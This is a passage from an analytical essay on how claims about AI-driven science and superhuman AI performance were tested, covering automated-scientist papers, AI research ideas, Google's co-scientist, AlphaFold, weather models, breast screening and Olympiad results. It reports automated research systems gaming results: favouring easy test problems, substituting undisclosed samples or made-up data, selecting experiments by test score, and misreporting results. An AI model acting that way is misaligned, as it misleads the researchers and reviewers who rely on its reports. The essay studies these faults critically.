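Yamada and colleagues were open about this. They compared themselves to a professor deciding which students' work is ready for submission, and said they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it would. In the Nature article of March 2026, Lu and colleagues added that they had sent papers to no other venue, which rules out unreported rejections elsewhere. They also argued that without human selection the system would still have produced the same papers, but among others and at greater cost. That is true, but reviewers would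 have had to read the others too, and the acceptance rate would probably have been lower.

In their article, Lu and colleagues list three criteria the team used to choose the manuscripts: a suitable topic, code that ran and correctly carried out the idea, and correct formatting. In the earlier report, Yamada and colleagues say that they also looked at each manuscript's "overall coherence and scientific quality". If they did, human judgment of the science helped decide what the reviewers saw.

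### What the workshop's reviewers missed

The accepted paper tested whether a penalty during training helps neural networks solve sums that combine familiar parts in new ways, and reported that it didn't. When Yamada and colleagues inspected the code, they found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. A network could have answered those sums from memory, so the test was a poor measure of how it handles new combinations. The penalty may well be useless, but this experiment is weak evidence either way.

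The description of the method was also misleading. It could make readers think the penalty applied to the network's internal memory (its hidden state), but the code applied it to the network's input. Yamada and colleagues reprint two reviews of the paper. One reviewer made this mistake, praising the idea of "squeezing the hidden representations", and gave the paper a 7. The other gave it a 6 but chose a confidence rating for people who quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. Neither reviewer mentioned the overlapping data.

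The team judged the paper good enough for the workshop, but none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. Sakana AI later said the paper had passed "a rigorous human peer-review process". The reviewers did score it blind, but what they missed makes it hard to call the process rigorous.

Human authors benefit from weak reviewing too. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, gave some of the same submissions to two separate committees. As Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues recount in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. The conference also doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line. Acceptance is therefore a noisy sign of quality for any paper, and a worse one for machine-generated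 papers, because a developer can produce many cheaply and report only the acceptances.

Another company, Intology, reported a success at a higher level. Its system Zochi produced a paper that passed review for the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. People were more involved this time, helping to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports that human experts also had to approve Zochi's work at three points before it could continue. The acceptance is therefore better evidence about a team of people using Zochi than about Zochi alone.

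### Faults that a finished paper hides

The AI Scientist-v2's makers found the overlap in the workshop paper only because they read the code. Luo and colleagues tested how often that system and Agent Laboratory, another automated scientist, produce four such hidden faults: choosing convenient test problems, data leakage, misusing performance measures, and reporting only the best results.

They invented a puzzle so that the language models could not have seen the answers in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the row is accepted or rejected. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape.

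To study how the systems choose test problems, the group made 20 versions of the puzzle, from very easy to very hard, and asked each system to pick four. They hid the difficulty and shuffled the list every time. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, which is arbitrary, though not cheating. The AI Scientist-v2 chose fairly evenly until the group showed it the best earlier score on each version. The share of its choices from the easiest fifth of the puzzles then rose from 18% to 47%. A reader of the finished paper would see four reasonable tests and a good average score, but wouldn't know that harder versions had been available.

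To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 30% of the labels in the test data. A program that had worked out the hidden rule perfectly would then score only 70%, because it would disagree with every reversed label. A score well above 70% would suggest that the system had used the test labels. The group also tried reversing 20% of the labels, which raises the limit to 80%.

The group found no sign that either system had accessed the test labels during training. But in some runs the systems replaced the data they were given with a smaller sample or data they made up, and didn't always disclose this in the paper. Agent Laboratory scored 71% in one run where the limit was 70%, which the group traced to an undisclosed sample. A small sample can by chance contain a smaller share of reversed labels, and made-up data may contain none.

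For the third fault, the group defined two equally good measures and arranged the data so that one would give a lower score. Neither system consistently reported the measure with the higher score. Their choices were still somewhat arbitrary, since they depended on which measure came first in the instructions. The systems also sometimes used a different measure from the one requested.

The clearest fault was how the systems chose which results to report. Machine-learning researchers normally keep the test data aside until they have settled on a method, because if they try many methods on the same test, the best score may be due to luck. Suppose 20 methods each guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions. On average they get 50 right, but the best of the 20 will typically get about 59. A paper that reports only that method would seem to show a real, if modest, success.

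Luo and colleagues had each system choose the best of five experiments. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the experiment with the best results in training now had the worst test score. A sound procedure would not use the test scores, so the choice would stay the same. Both systems favored experiments with high test scores, even when their other results were weak. Selecting experiments by test score is also a form of data leakage, although Luo and colleagues treat it separately.

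Finally, the group asked a language model to detect the four faults. It was right 51% of the time with only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the code and the records of each step. Human experts might do better from the paper alone, but nobody tested them. Some of the evidence isn't in the paper, though, such as how many experiments the system ran before choosing one. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the code and records for any research done by an automated system.

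### Original authors as judges

Kirgis and colleagues tried to avoid the weaknesses of peer review by finding better judges. They gave AI agents the main questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and asked authors from both papers, who had spent months on the same questions, to grade the results. The papers had not yet been published, so the agents could not look up the findings.

One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect changes in the character of the data fed to a particular kind of model. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model fees and access to powerful processors. It could delegate work to other agents and get comments from several AI reviewing tools.

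The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the paper on changed data got a 1. David Africa, who graded the first, called its experiments and choices of method "bizarre". Viet Nguyen, who graded the second, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed. Both papers were also over the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them unread.

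The agents' technical work was much better. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments, and needed human help with only one software bug. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, and were interested in one minor result on personas.

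The agents struggled when those ideas failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small experiments, and wrote a paper arguing that the task couldn't be done. In response to criticism from the AI reviewing tools, the agents mostly added cautions to the text and kept the same approach. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model fees unspent.

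These failures differ from those of the 2024 system. Kirgis and colleagues found no invented results in the final papers. Assistant agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Both agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. So Beel and colleagues' findings about crashed code and made-up numbers no longer describe the best systems, at least when those systems have a large budget. The outside test in 2025 cost about $6 a paper, while these agents each spent more than $1,000.

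Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. To let others judge, they published the reviews and, for one of the two questions, the full records (the original paper on the other question is still private).

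The test also didn't give a capable human researcher six days on the same question, and such a person might have failed to write a paper worthy of NeurIPS too. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped the agents, since the agents left so much of their budget unused and the graders objected mainly to their judgment. That is a good reason to think the papers were poor, but we still don't know how people would have done under the same limits.

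The rejections also do not overturn the workshop result, because a paper can be good enough for a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions and still fall well short of the standard at a conference like ICLR, which accepts about a third.

### Whether newer models write better papers

In the Nature article, Lu and colleagues reported that the AI Scientist's papers improve with each generation of language models. They tested the system with models released between 2023 and 2025, and papers written with newer models scored higher. On average, papers from recent models came close to workshop standard.

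The scores came from the team's latest reviewing program. On the papers from 2025, where leakage was impossible, it gave an accepted paper a higher score than a rejected one about 65% of the time. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment. Averaging over several papers reduces random error, so the upward trend may be real. But the scores would also rise, without any improvement in the research, if newer models were better at writing the kind of prose the program scores highly.

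Kirgis and colleagues had a similar difficulty with AI reviewers. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections the human graders later made. Both papers were bad, so this can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one. A different tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that opinion too much weight. A more recent comparison of four automated scientists, *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026), also relies on AI reviewers, so its rankings can only be as reliable as those reviewers.

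The evidence of progress is stronger for tasks that can be scored automatically. For example, Kirgis and colleagues cite reports of agents outperforming people at speeding up the training of small language models, where anyone can measure the time and the quality of the result. Such tasks don't require the agent to decide which question is worth asking or when to abandon an approach, and the agents in their own study failed at these decisions.

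Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the question about changed data with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running on OpenAI's own software. This agent found a realistic dataset, which the first agent had hardly used, but again ran experiments too small to support a conclusion and contributed nothing new. This time the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. They plan to test Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers.

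## Whether AI-generated research ideas are original and work when tried

A conference may reject an automated scientist's paper because of the idea, the experiment or the write-up, so some researchers have tested the ideas separately. In the best-known result, experts judged a language model's research ideas to be more novel than those of other experts.

### A blind comparison of proposals

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) reported that result in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas; 24 did both. Every idea had to concern prompting, or finding better ways to instruct a language model, because such projects need little computing power. The writers had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. They received $300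 each, and the five with the best-rated ideas received another $1,000.

A system built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied an idea on the same topic as each expert's. It looked up related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ran a tournament in which the model repeatedly picked the better of two proposals. The reviewers received the winners. Si picked a third group of proposals from the system's ideas by hand.

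All the proposals followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in a uniform style to hide who had written them. In a small check, experts trying to tell the human proposals from the AI ones were right half the time, no better than chance.

The reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84. The AI ideas Si had picked scored 5.81. The AI ideas' lead stayed statistically significant when the team counted each idea once and when they compared only scores from the same reviewer. The lead is moderate. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random AI idea gets a higher average novelty score than a random human idea about 66% of the time. Overall scores were nearly equal, at 4.85 for AI and 4.68 for the experts.

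The human baseline was weaker than it might seem, because the study compared the experts' ordinary ideas with the system's selected ones. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The system submitted the best of thousands of attempts.

The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and checked whether the ideas one half ranked in the top and bottom quarters were also rated high or low by the other half. The halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 66% to 72% in a similar test on conference papers. This much noise makes a difference harder to detect but doesn't by itself favor AI or human ideas. A bias shared by the reviewers could, for example if they mistake unfamiliar wording for an unfamiliar idea.

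### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

The team had planned from the start to have people carry out the ideas. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each researcher an idea from their preferred topics. Forty-three people finished, 19 with a human idea and 24 with an AI one. They had up to three months, spent an average of 103 hours, and each wrote a paper of at least four pages. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

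The table shows the average scores for these 43 ideas as proposals ("before") and as finished projects ("after").

| Measure, from 1 to 10 | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell more than the experts' on all four measures, and all four differences are significant. The experts' ideas kept their scores on every measure except the overall one. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores on all four measures, but none of those gaps is significant when each idea is counted once. The study therefore removes the evidence that the AI ideas were better, but it doesn't establish that they were worse. Si and colleagues say they could not confirm their preregistered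 hypothesis that the two groups would differ after execution.

Part of the fall may be due to chance. In the 2024 study, the AI ideas led the human ones on expected effectiveness by 0.4 to 0.5 points, depending on who had picked them. Among the 43 ideas that people carried out, the lead was 1.17. Some of these AI ideas had probably been overrated by chance, and a second group of reviewers would have scored them lower even without an experiment. This could explain up to about 0.8 of the 1.83 points by which the AI ideas fell further than the human ones on effectiveness. It can't explain the fall in novelty, where the lead among the 43 ideas was about the same as in the full study.

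Unequal effort is another possible explanation. People with AI ideas worked for 94 hours on average and people with human ideas for 113, although those with AI ideas knew their topics slightly better. Reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and almost the same for faithfulness to the original idea, so careless work on the AI ideas is unlikely to explain much of the result. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons, though one quit because the idea was too vague to carry out.

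All the ideas were about prompting, and the AI ones came from a 2024 model, so the experiment can't show how a 2026 model would do. It also can't show whether the same drop would occur in biology, where carrying out an idea can take years.

### Why flaws stay hidden in a proposal

Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the method will work, and many assumed it would. One wrote that an AI idea would deserve acceptance at any conference, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Reviewers who saw the experimental results objected that an AI method for making a chatbot more empathetic did little better than a basic instruction to show empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods and heavy computing requirements, which the reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

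A small calculation shows how this favors ambitious ideas. Suppose that a modest idea deserves a 5 if it works and has a 70% chance of working, while an ambitious one deserves a 7 but has a 20% chance. Either gets a 2 if it fails. A reader who assumes success will score them 5 and 7. After the experiments, their expected scores are

modest: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1

ambitious: 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.0

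The ambitious idea may still be the better choice if its success would be worth far more than a score of 7 suggests. But its high score as a proposal measures only how good it would be if it worked. The 2024 reviewers seem to have judged proposals this way, since their overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and barely with feasibility (0.10).

The system's selection tournament may have made the problem worse, because it rewarded proposals that looked good to a language model, including those whose flaws don't show on paper. Some AI proposals also included work that nobody could afford. One would have recruited native speakers and cultural experts to judge a model's answers, and a reviewer called this a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used a language model instead, and the new reviewers criticised the lack of human judges. All six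 such cases were AI ideas, but leaving them out did not change the study's conclusions.

### Experts told to look for the source

Some of the AI ideas were not original. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals made with a slightly cheaper version of the 2024 system, four were proposals that the system's makers had published as examples, and ten were papers by the first AI Scientist.

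The experts used a five-point scale. A 5 meant that the whole method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant that a significant part combined two or three earlier works without credit. For every 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the supposed source's authors and corrected the score if those authors disagreed. Twelve documents, or 24%, kept a 4 or 5 after this check. Including cases in which the source's authors could not be reached raises the total to 18, or 36%. The 12 confirmed cases were two of the four published examples, three of the ten AI Scientist papers, and seven of the 36 new proposals (19%).

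One of the published examples was a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a way of estimating how confident a language model should be in its answers. Its method matches the one in a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun part by part, in different words. For example, the proposal's "resonance graph" is the earlier paper's weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly items are linked. Reviewers in the 2024 study had given the proposal an overall score of 6, well above average. Lin, Trivedi and Sun confirmed the match.

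In 80 of their 298 reviews, the earlier reviewers linked to existing papers to explain why an idea wasn't new. But they spent about half an hour on each review, had to judge several other qualities and had no reason to suspect disguised copying. A reviewer's failure to recall a similar paper is weak evidence that none exists, especially when the proposal uses different terms for everything.

Experts who expect plagiarism may mistake ordinary resemblance for it, and in four cases the supposed source's own authors lowered the score by two points or more. The study's larger weakness is that nobody searched proposals by human researchers in the same way. Prompting is a crowded field, and some of the ideas in those proposals may also have been published already.

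The copying could still be enough to erase the AI ideas' lead in novelty. Suppose that the copied ideas had received the average score of 5.64 and deserved a 1. The average would then fall to the human level of 4.84 if the share of copies were

(5.64 − 4.84) / (5.64 − 1) ≈ 17%

That is slightly below the 19% found among the new proposals. The calculation assumes that none of the human ideas were copies, so it shows only how fragile the lead is. Reviewers in 2024 did rate the AI ideas as more novel, but there is no good evidence that the ideas actually were.

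Calling the text "plagiarism" also makes a claim about how it was produced. The model may have reworded the earlier paper from its training data, or it may have produced the same method from common knowledge. The experts could not tell which had happened by comparing the documents. In either case the method was not novel, because it was already in print.

### Why the automatic checks failed

The 2024 system checked its own proposals for copying. A language model wrote search queries for Semantic Scholar, which the AI Scientist also used, and compared each proposal with the ten most similar results. The check removed about 1% of proposals.

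To find where automated plagiarism detection fails, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. A language model given both the copy and its source recognised the copying in 89% of cases. When the model first had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, the rate fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o. The main difficulty was therefore finding the source, because a search for a disguised term such as "resonance graph" is unlikely to turn up an article about adjacency matrices.

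Turnitin, a plagiarism service that matches text, caught none of the 36 copies in a sample. OpenScholar, a research tool that searches 45 million papers, also caught none. These were easy cases, because each copy had a single source. The test set contained no original proposals, so it doesn't show how often the methods would wrongly flag original work.

The AI ideas were also very similar to one another. Only about 200 of the 4,000 on each topic were distinct, so generating more mostly produced repeats. Gupta and Pruthi found that the titles of AI proposals were about three quarters as varied as titles by people. Later researchers describe the early results more cautiously. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) refers to ideas "perceived as highly novel" but often less feasible or less well grounded. It compares the whole range of ideas from each source instead of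 rating them one at a time.

### Google's co-scientist and the borrowed tails

The most disputed case of an original AI idea comes from microbiology. Google's AI co-scientist is a group of programs, built on its Gemini model, that propose, debate and revise hypotheses. José Penadés of Imperial College London studies small pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. Some of these pieces build a protein shell like a virus's but need a tail from a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, to enter a new cell. The puzzle was how the same pieces of DNA got into so many bacterial species.

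Penadés and his colleagues had found, but not yet published, that the shells can take tails from different phages, which lets them enter different species. According to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, they gave the system a question they had thought about for over ten years and recently studied in the laboratory. Within two days, it produced a top-ranked hypothesis that matched their finding. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues later described the test in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Cell, 2025).

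Critics pointed out that the Imperial team had published a paper in 2023 on how these elements take tails from phages, and that the system had been given it. ArnoldIT's blog post *Google AI* (2025) repeats the charge that the 2023 paper contained "a version of the hypothesis", which the BBC's report had left out.

The 2023 paper contained only part of the answer. At the time, the team thought an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The system may have reached the right answer because it ignored a limit the researchers had taken for granted. Penadés said that everything had been published "but in different bits", and that the system put the bits together.

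Supporters can reply that many good human hypotheses also combine published facts, and that the final step had not been published. In an interview quoted in the forum discussion *Sparks of original thought*, Penadés said the system had also offered four other hypotheses that all made sense, including one his team had never considered and had begun to study. That hypothesis could be better evidence of originality than the famous match if experiments support it and nobody had proposed it before.

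The critics are right that the system started with more than the scientists had ten years earlier. It received a well-chosen question from people who knew the answer, along with the most relevant paper. A fairer comparison would be with a few microbiologists outside the team who were given the same question and paper. News reports also compared different tasks. Dolan (2025), in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, compared the system's answer with years of human work. The system only proposed the hypothesis, while those years also included the experiments that showed it to be true.

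The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the co-scientist made a correct and useful inference from published work before the answer was public, which a search engine would not have done. One success on a question picked by specialists can't show how often its hypotheses are right.

### Later laboratory results

Researchers have since tested some of the co-scientist's other suggestions. Dolan reports that drug candidates it identified for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, worked in a laboratory model of the disease. The critics quoted by ArnoldIT say people had already studied those drugs for this purpose. Both claims may be true, since testing whether a drug has an effect doesn't show whether the idea of using it is new. In a separate test on leukaemia, scientists reviewed the system's list of candidates and chose which ones to try, and some of these slowed cancer cells in the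 laboratory.

Nature published the main paper on the system on 19 May 2026. According to Nature Asia's summary (2026), the developers intend the system to work with researchers, and a scientist would always be involved. On the same day, Google DeepMind's *Accelerating discovery of liver disease mechanisms* (2026) described how the researcher Filippo Menolascina uses the system to look for new drug combinations and to study why the approved drug resmetirom helps only some patients. This is the company's account of its own product, and a promising combination would still need trials in patients.

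In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (August 2026), Schmidgall and colleagues connected the co-scientist to a partly automated chemical reactor. The co-scientist designed a safer way to make MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials, and the reactor produced a layered material with important structural similarities to MXenes. As with the A-Lab's powders, a similar structure does not yet prove that the intended compound formed. But the idea was tried in a physical experiment, unlike most of the ideas in these studies.

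### How to test whether an idea is new

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* calls validating a coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders and policymakers. The cases above suggest a way to do this.

A search for earlier work should start from the idea's mechanism, described without its invented names: what goes in, what happens to it and what comes out. For example, searching for "a table of how strongly a model's answers are linked" is more likely to find the 2023 paper than searching for "resonance graph". Searching in the vocabulary of neighbouring fields also helps, because the same method may have another name there.

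Specialists then look for a source for each idea and are told to assume that one exists. They should receive human and AI ideas mixed together without labels. This would provide the comparison that the plagiarism study lacked and reveal experts who find copying in almost everything. Whoever wrote a suspected source should check the match.

Testers also need to record when the model's training data ends and which papers it received or could look up. Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to consider only papers available by April 2024, the end of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data. If an idea matches a paper from before that date, the model may have learned the idea from the paper. A match with a later paper is evidence in the system's favor if the system had no access to drafts or talks. Si and colleagues prepared such a test in July 2024 by storing AI ideas on 23 topics to compare with papers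 that a conference would accept that autumn.

Finally, people have to carry the ideas out, choosing them at random so that nobody can pick only the promising ones. This is expensive. The gap in overall score after execution was 0.56 points. If scores vary between ideas about as much as they did in 2024, with a standard deviation near 1.25, a study with an 80% chance of detecting such a gap would need roughly

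16 × (1.25 / 0.56)² ≈ 80 ideas in each group

At 103 hours per idea, that is more than 16,000 hours of work. Scoring each idea before and after execution requires fewer projects because each idea is compared with itself. So 43 projects were enough to show that the AI ideas' scores fell further, but not which group was better after execution.

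## How well-measured successes were tested

Some claims of superhuman performance can be checked against an outcome that neither the developers nor a panel of judges controls, such as the result of a game or whether a cancer appears after screening. AI systems have done well on several tests of this kind. Such claims are easier to settle than claims about research ideas, which can take months to test and still leave reviewers disagreeing about the result.

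### Go: champions and hostile opponents

DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's top Go players, in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory on a board. The match was named after DeepMind, but the rules of Go determined the winner.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, but an evenly matched player would have had a 19% chance of winning at least four of the five games. In May 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, by three games to none. An evenly matched player would win at least seven of eight games only 3.5% of the time, so the two matches together are much better evidence than the first alone.

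Neither match showed how such a program would do against an opponent trained specifically to exploit its weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, by luring it into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. Human experts could learn the method and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. Even versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack remained vulnerable.

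KataGo is a different program from AlphaGo, although the attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs. The finding doesn't invalidate any victory over a champion. But a Go program is tested only against the opponents it plays, so one that beats the best players at ordinary Go can still lose to a weaker player who knows the attack.

### Protein structures: AlphaFold 2 at CASP14

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Since 1994, a competition called CASP (Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction) has tested how well researchers can predict that shape from the amino acid sequence. Every two years, its organisers collect structures that laboratories have recently solved but not released, or are still solving. They send out only the sequences, and groups typically have three weeks to return their predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction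 by AlphaFold2*. Assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory structures. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* describes the procedure as double-blind and as the field's gold standard.

The main measure, GDT_TS, starts by laying the predicted structure over the measured one. It takes the share of amino acids whose central carbon atom is within 1 ångström of the right place, then the shares within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, and averages the four. If the shares are 60%, 80%, 92% and 100%, the score is

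(60 + 80 + 92 + 100) / 4 = 83

Largely random predictions score around 20, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came first at CASP14 in 2020. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* reports that AlphaFold 2's score was two to three times that of the next group. The ranking used Z-scores, which measure how far a group is above the average of all groups, so this doesn't mean that the predictions were two to three times as accurate. The TM-score gives a better idea of the difference. It runs from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 means that the overall fold is right. The table shows average TM-scores from *Protein Structure Prediction*, a review that evaluated several methods on the CASP14 targets.

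| Targets | AlphaFold 2 | Best other group listed | Best automatic server listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 87 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 22 with an easily found related structure | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 28 with a related structure that is hard to find | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 14 borderline cases | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 23 with no detectable related structure | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

AlphaFold 2's lead was largest on proteins with no known structure to copy from, which makes the lead hard to explain by memorisation. The competition was also strong, because the other groups were specialists using their best prediction software.

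CASP used laboratory structures as the reference standard, so a prediction could at best match the laboratory result, and the test couldn't show whether AlphaFold 2 was better than a laboratory at determining structures. The organisers choose targets that are harder on average than a random sample of recently solved structures. But a laboratory had solved or expected to solve the structure of every target, so the results are weaker evidence about proteins that resist measurement. An average of 0.91 can also include some poor predictions, which matter to anyone working on those proteins.

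### Weather: past forecasts and live ones

Weather forecasts can be checked within days. AI developers usually compare their programs with the physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which calculates how air, heat and moisture move and has long been among the most accurate in the world. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2023, learned instead from weather records from 1979 to 2017. Its developers had it forecast the weather of 2018 and compared the results with ECMWF's main forecast on 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time. GraphCast was more accurate on about 90% of them.

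GraphCast's developers ran this test themselves on past weather, so it was not blind. They scored forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather that combines direct measurements with short forecasts from ECMWF's own physical model. The reconstruction fills the gaps between weather stations but can contain the physical model's errors, and GraphCast was trained on the same kind of data.

Weather forecasts are usually scored by squared error, which can reward vagueness. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances, and leave the other dry. A forecaster who picks one town is right half the time and 20 mm wrong in both towns the other half, for a mean squared error of 200. A forecaster who predicts 10 mm in each town is always 10 mm wrong, for a mean squared error of 100. The second forecast scores better, although neither town ever gets 10 mm. A program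 trained to reduce squared error may therefore produce forecasts that are too smooth to warn of extreme weather.

Live forecasts are a stricter test. On 25 February 2025, ECMWF began running its machine-learned model, AIFS, alongside its physical model. It reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, including tropical cyclone tracks. On 1 July 2025 it added a version that produces a range of possible forecasts, which lets forecasters see the different paths a storm might take. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted storm tracks more accurately than the main American physical model. That comparison used the storms' actual tracks, but the season's 13 named storms are a small sample.

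These tests compared software with software, so they don't show that AI beats human forecasters, who look at several models before issuing a warning. GraphCast and AIFS can outperform the forecasts of ECMWF's physical system but still depend on it, because it helps to produce the estimate of current conditions that they start each forecast from.

### Breast screening: the MASAI trial

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI and excluded 19 from the analysis, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University. The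 trial therefore tested radiologists supported by AI, not AI alone.

In the first results, radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading and cancer detection rose by 29%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If each reading counts equally, a 44% reduction means an average of 1.12 readings per woman instead of two, so about 12% of mammograms still had two readers. Epocrates describes the method as "AI-enabled single reading", which overlooks those cases.

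Some of the additional cancers that screening finds might never have harmed the patient, so finding more cancers does not by itself show that screening has improved. The trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), therefore counted interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This met the trial's standard for non-inferiority, meaning that the rate with AI was not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

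In the press, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* went further, saying that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The 12% is the difference between 1.55 and 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, or roughly 82 cases against 93 in groups of about 53,000. A simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about a third fewer interval cancers to almost a fifth more. The trial shows that AI support probably did no serious harm on this measure, but not that it reduced interval cancers.

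The evidence for better detection is stronger. Epocrates reports a sensitivity of 73.8% in the control group and a statistically significant difference between the groups. At that sensitivity, with 1.76 cancers missed per 1,000 women, screening would have found about 5.0 per 1,000. A 29% increase would bring this to 6.4. With 1.55 missed, the sensitivity with AI would be 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher detection did not come from sending more healthy women for further tests.

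The Swedish Cancer Society and other public or charitable bodies funded the trial. It compared AI-supported screening with double reading, which had outperformed every AI system in the large screening studies that Freeman and colleagues reviewed. MASAI doesn't show how AI would perform without radiologists or in countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram, and it has not shown whether fewer women die. AJMC quotes lead author Jessie Gommers as saying the results potentially justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload.

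### Mathematics: Olympiad grades and machine-checked proofs

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets secondary-school students six new problems each year, worth seven points each. In 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The Olympiad's own graders marked Google DeepMind's answers. Three former medallists marked OpenAI's, according to Scientific American, and the company posted the proofs online. OpenAI's system had the same two 4.5-hour sessions as the students and no access to the internet or other tools.

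The problems were new, so the systems could not have learned the answers in training. But 26 of the 630 students scored higher, which puts the systems among the best young competitors rather than above them. The systems had the same amount of time as the students, but this did not mean they had equal resources. Asher (2025) pointed out in a forum discussion among users of the proof-checking language Lean that nobody outside OpenAI knew how much computing its system had used.

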